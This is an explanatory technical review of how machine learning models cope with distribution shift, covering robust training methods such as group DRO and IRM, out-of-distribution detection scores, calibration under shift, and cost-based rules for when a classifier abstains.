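minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If 𝒬 is too small, it may leave out the real deployment distribution. If it is too large, the model prepares for conditions that will never occur. The group version divides the training data into known groups and lets 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the objective becomes

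minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of E_g[loss(θ)]

Distributionally robust training addresses shifts in the proportions of known groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on two sets of images. The first showed birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The second contained celebrity portraits, and blond men made up less than 1% of its training images.

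| Training method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Hair colour, average | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

On the hair-colour task, group DRO alone did not help the worst group. The network had fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the blond men, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero. With a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, the network made some errors on the training data. Ordinary training concentrated these errors in the rare group, while group DRO spread them more evenly across groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

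Group DRO needs someone to name the groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proved that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission either makes group DRO no better than ordinary training on the remaining groups, or allows a solution that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The paper's method needs no group labels. It finds the directions in a trained network's features where errors concentrate and corrects the output only along those. It raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 6.1 points on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients. Without group labels, some older methods did substantially worse than ordinary training on the heart data.

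### Looking for relationships that hold everywhere

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, proposed using the differences between training sources to find shortcuts. If cows stand on grass in Irish photographs but often on city streets in Indian ones, the link between grass and cows varies by country while the link between a cow's shape and its label does not. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ on which one final classifier w is the best possible in every training environment e:

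minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ), where w is optimal on φ in every e

Here Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve, so the practical version fixes w as the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise over φ: Σₑ { Lₑ(φ) + γ [slope of Lₑ(w·φ) at w = 1]² }

A slope of zero means that scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

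The standard test uses coloured handwritten digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A model trained the ordinary way relies on colour, so if colour later matches the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. A model trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on shape and remains 75% accurate.

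Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers slightly. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives each predictor's squared-error loss, including its loss when the colour correlation reverses and colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | After colour reverses |
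|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full version | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training after the reversal. Its penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and a predictor that relies even more on colour can pass that check. This failure occurs even with unlimited data, so collecting more examples would not fix it.

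*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for a linear model, IRM finds the right features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of variation between them. Ten hospitals would not be enough if hospitals differed in twenty independent ways. For non-linear models, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and is almost identical to the ideal one on the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model far from those data. If the misleading correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero.

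Researchers have proposed repairs to IRM. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses of 0.64 and 0.29 for a modified objective on two versions of the coloured-digit task, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for the better of two ways of training IRM. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.69, so on the first version the model trained with IRM had learned nothing useful and the one trained with the modified objective only a little. Both versions are synthetic and have a single known shortcut.

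### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had reported improvements from dozens of domain generalisation methods, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also helped invent IRM, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their software, DomainBed, covered seven image datasets, each with several domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one, training 45,900 networks in all.

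With a modern network, varied augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best published results on the four datasets used for the comparison. No specialised method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point. The table shows four of the nine methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of features across domains.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the hidden domain |
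|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

The last two columns differ only in how the researchers chose settings such as the strength of the penalty. IRM did much better than ordinary training on coloured digits when they chose its settings using labelled examples from the hidden domain, but nobody has those labels before deployment. The advantage disappeared when they chose the settings using the training domains, because a model that relies on colour scores well there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

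In DomainBed, choosing settings on held-out examples from all the training domains worked better than holding out one whole training domain at a time. For ordinary training, the averages were 67.0% and 63.8%. But about 2.5 points of that 3.2-point gap come from the coloured digits, so this is weak evidence about natural images. A reply, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022), recommends holding out whole domains. It attributes much of the erratic ranking of methods in DomainBed to model complexity, since tuning left some networks effectively more complex than others. On this view, the benchmark partly measured how well its random search had tuned each method.

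Papers on newer methods have claimed gains on the same benchmark. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) matches the whole distribution of losses across domains instead of the average loss, and reports higher accuracy than earlier specialised methods. It also describes a drop in performance that may come from overfitting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had claimed only that large gains over a strong baseline were hard to find, not that improvement was impossible. They also doubted whether some of the datasets were realistic, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few.

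### Changing the data or part of the model

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, with their labels unchanged. DomainBed used random crops, mirror images, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, because a network trained on the same cow in many tints can no longer rely on tint. It therefore addresses covariate shift that the developer can imitate. Converting the coloured digits to grey would remove their shortcut completely, but only because we already know that the shortcut is colour. Augmentation can also remove useful features, such as the colour that separates ripe fruit from unripe.

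Another approach keeps most of a trained network and retrains only its last layer, which turns features into an answer. In ResNet-50 with two classes, this layer has about 4,000 of the network's more than 23 million parameters, so a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label may be enough to retrain it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that networks trained on the bird pictures had often learned good features of the birds as well as the backgrounds, and that retraining the last layer could make the networks rely more on the birds. The method works only if the network has already learned the right features, so it could not have fixed the networks that learned the digits but nothing about the vehicles beside them. It also requires someone to know the shortcut, or at least to collect balanced examples.

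Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained model on a narrow dataset usually improves accuracy on that dataset but can reduce robustness elsewhere. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, a paper from 2021. They averaged each parameter of the original model with the same parameter after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_fine-tuned

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each model gets in the average. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, averaging improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose too. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. But the original model must already be reasonably good at the task, and averaging can't add knowledge that both models lack. The models must also be related, because averaging two networks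 trained separately from different random seeds usually produces one that doesn't work at all.

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to update the model during use. Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts a small set of scaling parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40% but 0.33 for 90% and 10%. This can correct changes that affect all inputs in a similar way, such as blur or a new camera's colours, as long as most of the model's initial predictions are right.

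If those guesses are wrong, the method makes the model more certain of its errors. A model that always gives the same answer with full confidence has zero entropy, so adaptation can also produce such a model, particularly with small batches or batches in which one class dominates. A clinic that scans twenty healthy people in a row could push the model towards calling everyone healthy, and the rise in confidence would make the failure harder to notice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered adaptation during use promising, but it means the model keeps changing after its developers have tested it.

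### What broad pretraining adds

Broad pretraining has a better record on natural photographs than most specialised training methods. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. Its effective robustness was far higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, so the cause of the improvement was unclear.

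In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the variety of those images, the use of language during training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function. To isolate the training method, they recovered the original Flickr text for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained on those images and captions the way CLIP was trained, but the robustness gain did not appear. They concluded that the more varied training distribution was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

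Model size doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since larger networks trained on the same data mostly stayed on the line that Miller and colleagues found. The hurricane experiments also suggest that variety matters more than quantity.

Pretraining probably improves robustness mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. This benefit is limited because web images include few tissue slides from a particular hospital's scanner. Developers often can't inspect the pretraining data well enough to know which conditions the data covers.

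### Training against many shortcuts at once

Broadly pretrained models still use shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers looked for errors that might have come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. For each of these questions, the team generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature. This left 124 distinct shortcuts.

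On the original 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The way the questions were selected guaranteed GPT-4o a low score, but the other models failed on them too. Larger models were not consistently better. Llama 3.2 scored 37.9% with 11 billion parameters and 31.5% with 90 billion.

The team then fine-tuned two of the smaller models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL, which has 7 billion parameters.

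| Fine-tuning data | Questions with unseen shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original shortcut questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated shortcut images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated shortcut images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training models on generated images for some shortcuts more than doubled their accuracy on shortcuts they had not seen, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. For Llama, accuracy on unseen shortcuts rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that they had previously relied on shortcuts to get some ordinary questions right. Another possibility is that they partly learned to avoid the most obvious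 answer, which helps only when that answer is usually wrong. The held-out set had only about 25 shortcuts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A prompt that warned about misleading features had a smaller effect but reduced ordinary accuracy much less. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original shortcut questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only about two points.

### The price of robust training

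Recent theory describes a similar trade-off for DRO. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, studied the version in which 𝒬 contains every distribution within a distance r of the training data. They measured distance by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Their upper bound on the extra loss in deployment has the form

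extra loss ≤ L × (distance from 𝒬 to the deployment distribution) + C(r) + a term that does not depend on r

where L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. If the real shift has size D, the distance in brackets is D − r until r reaches D, and zero after that. The penalty C(r) keeps growing with r. A developer who sets r too low leaves part of the shift uncovered, and one who sets it above D pays more for no further protection. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but the full distance D counts against it.

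A developer can't use this bound to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose, but it shows that the best r depends on the size of the shift, which can't be determined from the training data. Li and colleagues found that DRO is the better choice when a developer knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction. When the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, a related method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets a tolerable loss in advance and limits how quickly the loss can grow as conditions move away from the training data. In their example of a supply network facing higher demand than in the past, both methods lead to larger initial orders and so fewer emergency deliveries later. If demand does not rise, the money spent on the extra stock is wasted.

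## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

No training method prepares a model for every shift, so developers also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Most detectors take the score from the classifier, which was trained only to distinguish its own classes. These detectors catch some kinds of unfamiliar input almost every time and others hardly at all.

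### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes it knows, a classifier of cats and dogs has to divide 100% between the two even if the picture shows an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may be very confident if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

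A network's confidence can rise as inputs move further from the training data. Many networks extrapolate in straight lines, as in the example of y = x², so the gap between two logits can keep growing. If the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 88%. Further out in the same direction, where the gap has reached 10, the probability is 99.995%. Softmax confidence reflects how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundary between classes, and its formula doesn't account for whether any training examples were nearby.

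### Four scores for familiarity

Softmax confidence still carries some information. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel, reports that a model's highest softmax probability tends to be greater for correct answers than for wrong answers or out-of-distribution inputs. They proposed this probability as a simple baseline for later methods. The table adds three popular alternatives.

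| Score | Formula | Value that suggests novelty | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k p_k | Low | The output probabilities |
| Energy | −ln Σ_k exp(z_k) | High | The logits |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k) | High | Internal features and labelled training examples |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(average p) − average H(p) | High | Several separately trained networks |

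h is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer, μ_k is the average of those features for class k in the training data, and C is their covariance, which describes how they normally vary. H is entropy, −Σ p ln p. Only the ensemble requires extra training. Developers can set all four thresholds using only familiar data.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their values. Logits of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, but the first pair has an energy of about −12 and the second about −2. Training tends to raise the correct class's logit on familiar images, so low energy suggests strong evidence for some known class. But logits can also grow without limit far from the training data, so an unfamiliar input may have very low energy too.

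Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, accounting for how much those features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 from the average adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

An ensemble can distinguish an ambiguous picture from one on which its members disagree. The disagreement score is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks both give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", both entropies are 0.69, so the score is zero, and the picture may simply show both animals. If one network gives 90% to "cat" and the other gives 90% to "dog", the average prediction is again 50% each, but each network's entropy is only 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. This score also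 fails when the networks rely on the same shortcut, because they can then agree on an unfamiliar input.

### Inputs that fool the scores

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test images. Logit-based scores, including maximum softmax probability and energy, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. These scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped surfaces.

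The same scores can flag familiar images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one class is reasonable. When the researchers used the scores to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6.

Feature distances have a different weakness. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks never had to learn what separates a cat from a dog. When the researchers tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537. Even when the network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer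 can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

Adding familiar data to the training set can also make ensemble disagreement less useful, because with enough data the plausible models converge on the same answers, even for inputs unlike any in the training set. In a small experiment with a related method, which estimates uncertainty about a network's last layer, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

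Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. To estimate how well any feature-based score could do at best, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a hard test, this classifier was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC even when it used features from a very large DINOv2 model. A non-linear classifier might have done somewhat better, but an ordinary detector has no unfamiliar examples to train on.

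### Near and far novelty

The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near out-of-distribution inputs as coming from new classes similar in meaning to the familiar ones. Far out-of-distribution inputs differ substantially in content or domain. For a dog-breed classifier, a breed it wasn't trained on would be a near input, and a handwritten digit would be a far one.

The table gives results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses CLIP. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

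| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes (near) | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, other everyday objects (near) | 0.842 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.9997 | 0.01% |

A detector can score almost perfectly on one test and miss most unfamiliar inputs on another. CLIP's web training data probably includes many images similar to those used to test it, so these tests mainly measure whether it can detect that an image lies outside a given list of classes. They are weaker evidence of how well it detects images unlike anything in its pretraining data.

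The best score can also change from one far dataset to another. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average AUCs over three far datasets of 0.852 for maximum softmax probability, 0.895 for energy and 0.743 for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than energy on textures (0.898 against 0.887) and much worse on nature photographs (0.637 against 0.906).

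### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A system could do without a separate detector if its confidence fell in step with its accuracy. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the N answers are in bin b. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

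Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides every logit by one number, T, which developers fit on held-out familiar data. With T = 2, a gap of 4 between two logits becomes 2, and 98% confidence becomes 88%. The model's choice of class stays the same.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling, ensembles and other methods on images, text and advertising data. For the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and small shifts but poorly on large ones, and on shifted advertising data it gave worse probabilities than the unadjusted model. Ensembles did best overall, and about five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

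Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image model designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

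This improvement is partly a coincidence, because shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy and the newer models started with too little confidence. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of another new model, EVA, by 0.034 under the most severe distortions. Careful calibration on familiar data can therefore make a system more overconfident in bad conditions. Hekler and colleagues also found that results on web photographs were a poor guide to results on medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers of either generation.

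Current models can be well calibrated under moderate shift. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.92 percentage points for a CLIP-type model without further training and 2.03 points with its own tuning method. Calibration was much worse on satellite images obscured by simulated cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, the pretrained networks that supply features to a small classifier. On two datasets of colour images, ECE rose from 2.3 points in clear conditions to 44 under simulated cloud for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 2.4 to 25 for general-purpose encoders. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the decline in calibration.

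The encoders' internal features help explain the problem. When images were distorted, the satellite encoders' features shifted less than those of the general encoders but lost just as much information about the task. A cloudy image could therefore get a distance score that marks it as fairly familiar, even after its features have lost the useful information.

Language models can state their confidence in words, but how well it matches their accuracy varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, whether the evidence was easy to find or buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clear and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models gave better probabilities than its human tester on multiple-choice questions,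 but newer models were not always better calibrated.

Open research problems are a harder test, since no model's training data can contain the solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. After excluding 13, they asked it to resolve the other 87. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, so they helped predict which problems it would solve but were far from reliable.

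### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs normally has no examples of them to learn from. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when detection is possible in principle under this condition. It calls detection learnable if one training method, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

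One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the two look identical. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule is to accept everything, which gives 10% errors. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule is to reject everything, which also gives 10% errors. Familiar training data contain no information about the share of unfamiliar inputs, so the developer has to choose one rule for both situations. Either rule gives 90% errors in the situation it doesn't suit. Fang and colleagues proved that overlap can make detection unlearnable in much less extreme cases too.

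Removing the overlap is not always enough. A finite set of familiar examples is consistent with many possible boundaries, and unfamiliar inputs may begin just beyond any of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". They also proved that detection is learnable in some cases, including when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both meaning and style. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the theory from error rates to AUC.

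Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. But unless the size of that region is limited, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough. Smoothness assumptions can also make detection learnable when there is no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthen the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is insufficient even under a weaker definition of learning.

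These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so they rule out a general claim to detect anything new, but not a good detector for a particular factory or road. An example shows why the kind of novelty matters. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of the familiar data would assign them the same probability density. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is only about 1/400 as likely.

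### Harmless novelty and familiar mistakes

Even a perfect novelty detector might not meet a developer's needs. A model should cope with a new camera or a slightly noisy image, and alarms about such inputs are a nuisance if its answers are right. The model can also be wrong about inputs that look ordinary. Li and colleagues argue that existing methods confuse detecting unfamiliar inputs with detecting wrong answers.

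Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it less robust. In outlier exposure, developers add unfamiliar images to the training data and train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on distorted images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

An experiment with simulated radar images directly tested whether familiarity predicts accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks, differing only in their random starting values, to recognise ten types of target in images with heavy added noise. A detector flagged an image if its features were too far from those of the nearest training image, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table shows two of the networks.

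| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: correct | Network D: flagged | Network D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real radar, similar angle | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |

Most of the noise-free simulated images triggered alarms, yet both networks classified them very well. The real images from a similar angle triggered fewer alarms, but both networks made more mistakes on them. On the steep-angle images, network D had more alarms than network A and was three times as accurate. Across all 50 networks, the share of images judged familiar had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the four datasets, the real images from a similar angle, where it was just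 0.36.

This is good evidence against using the share of images flagged to estimate accuracy or to choose between networks. It is weaker evidence against using alarms on individual images. Among the real images from a similar angle, network A was right on 76.3% of those the detector classed as familiar and 52.2% of those it flagged, and network D was right on 91.7% and 77.8%. The detector also flagged all 7,200 ordinary photographs and all 7,200 images of pure noise, which these networks could not have classified correctly. The steep-angle set had only 114 images, of just two types of target.

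One response to the complaint about harmless novelty is to penalise detectors for flagging it. The "full-spectrum" evaluation in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) does this by counting distorted images, drawings and new photographs of known classes as familiar. Another response is to train a classifier with an extra "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as something else but often failed on hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. The approach suits a factory with a few known types of foreign object much better than a public road.

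### Concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged

All the scores above are functions of the input, s(x). Pure concept shift changes the correct labels but leaves the distribution of inputs, P(x), unchanged, as it would if every cat counted as a dog from tomorrow. The distribution of s(x) and the rate of alarms therefore stay the same for any s. Monitoring the whole stream of inputs instead of single ones would not help.

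Tamang and colleagues also count mixed cases, where P(x) changes too, as concept shift. An input score may raise an alarm in these cases because the inputs look different, but it can't show which answers have changed. Finding that out requires new labels or other information about outcomes, such as later diagnoses or repayments.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs give these results:

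| | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 950 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. The arithmetic is the same as in the screening test, but with a much rarer condition. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

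The example also overstates how well current detectors work. The CLIP-based method above accepted 60.9% of the near images in NINCO at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it caught only 39.1%. If unfamiliar inputs were as rare as in the example, about one of its alarms in 130 would be real. If two detectors as good as the one in the table made independent errors, about 27% of the alarms they agreed on would be real, although requiring agreement would lower the share of unfamiliar inputs caught to 90%. But detectors that use scores from the same network often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

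Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. A system that responds to an alarm by taking a second photograph can tolerate many false alarms. If a person spends one minute on each alarm in the table, reviewing them all takes about 850 hours, and 50 unfamiliar inputs still go undetected.

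## When should a model decline to answer, and what should it output instead?

A model that declines uncertain cases usually makes fewer errors, but each refusal has a drawback, such as taking up a doctor's time or making a patient wait. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, is the standard way to balance errors against refusals.

### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention c. If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, then answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is no more expensive than abstaining when

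1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c

If an error has a cost of 1 and abstaining has a cost of c = 0.1, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. With two classes and c above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%. The cost of abstaining can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, c(x).

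The rule only requires the model to be right about which side of the threshold p is on. If c = 0.2, for example, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Overconfidence under distribution shift makes a model answer when it should abstain. Suppose abstaining is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer (c = 0.1) and a model gives 95% confidence in each of 1,000 cases. If that confidence is accurate, answering them all produces 50 errors, while abstaining on them all is as bad as 100 errors. If accuracy falls to 80% in new conditions, answering produces 200 errors and is twice as bad as abstaining, but the model still answers because its confidence is above the rule's 90% threshold. This 15-point gap is realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about as much in the test with buried evidence.

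### Certifying a threshold

Developers who can't estimate c often set a maximum error rate for the answers the model gives. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but only 40 in the 800 cases where its confidence is highest and 10 in the top 500. Its selective risk is then 10% at full coverage, 5% at 80% coverage and 2% at 50% coverage. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 10% and abstaining would not make the remaining answers more reliable.

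The curve comes from a finite sample, so a threshold may look safe by chance. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) describes how to certify a threshold with an exact test on fresh held-out data. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 10%, and the model makes E errors on the n cases above the threshold. The developer calculates how likely E or fewer errors would be if the true risk were exactly 10%. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. When E is zero, the condition is 0.9^n ≤ 0.05, the same calculation as in the rule of three, and 29 cases are enough. The developer tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from stricter to looser, and stops at the first failure. This prevents the developer from searching through many thresholds for one that passes by chance.

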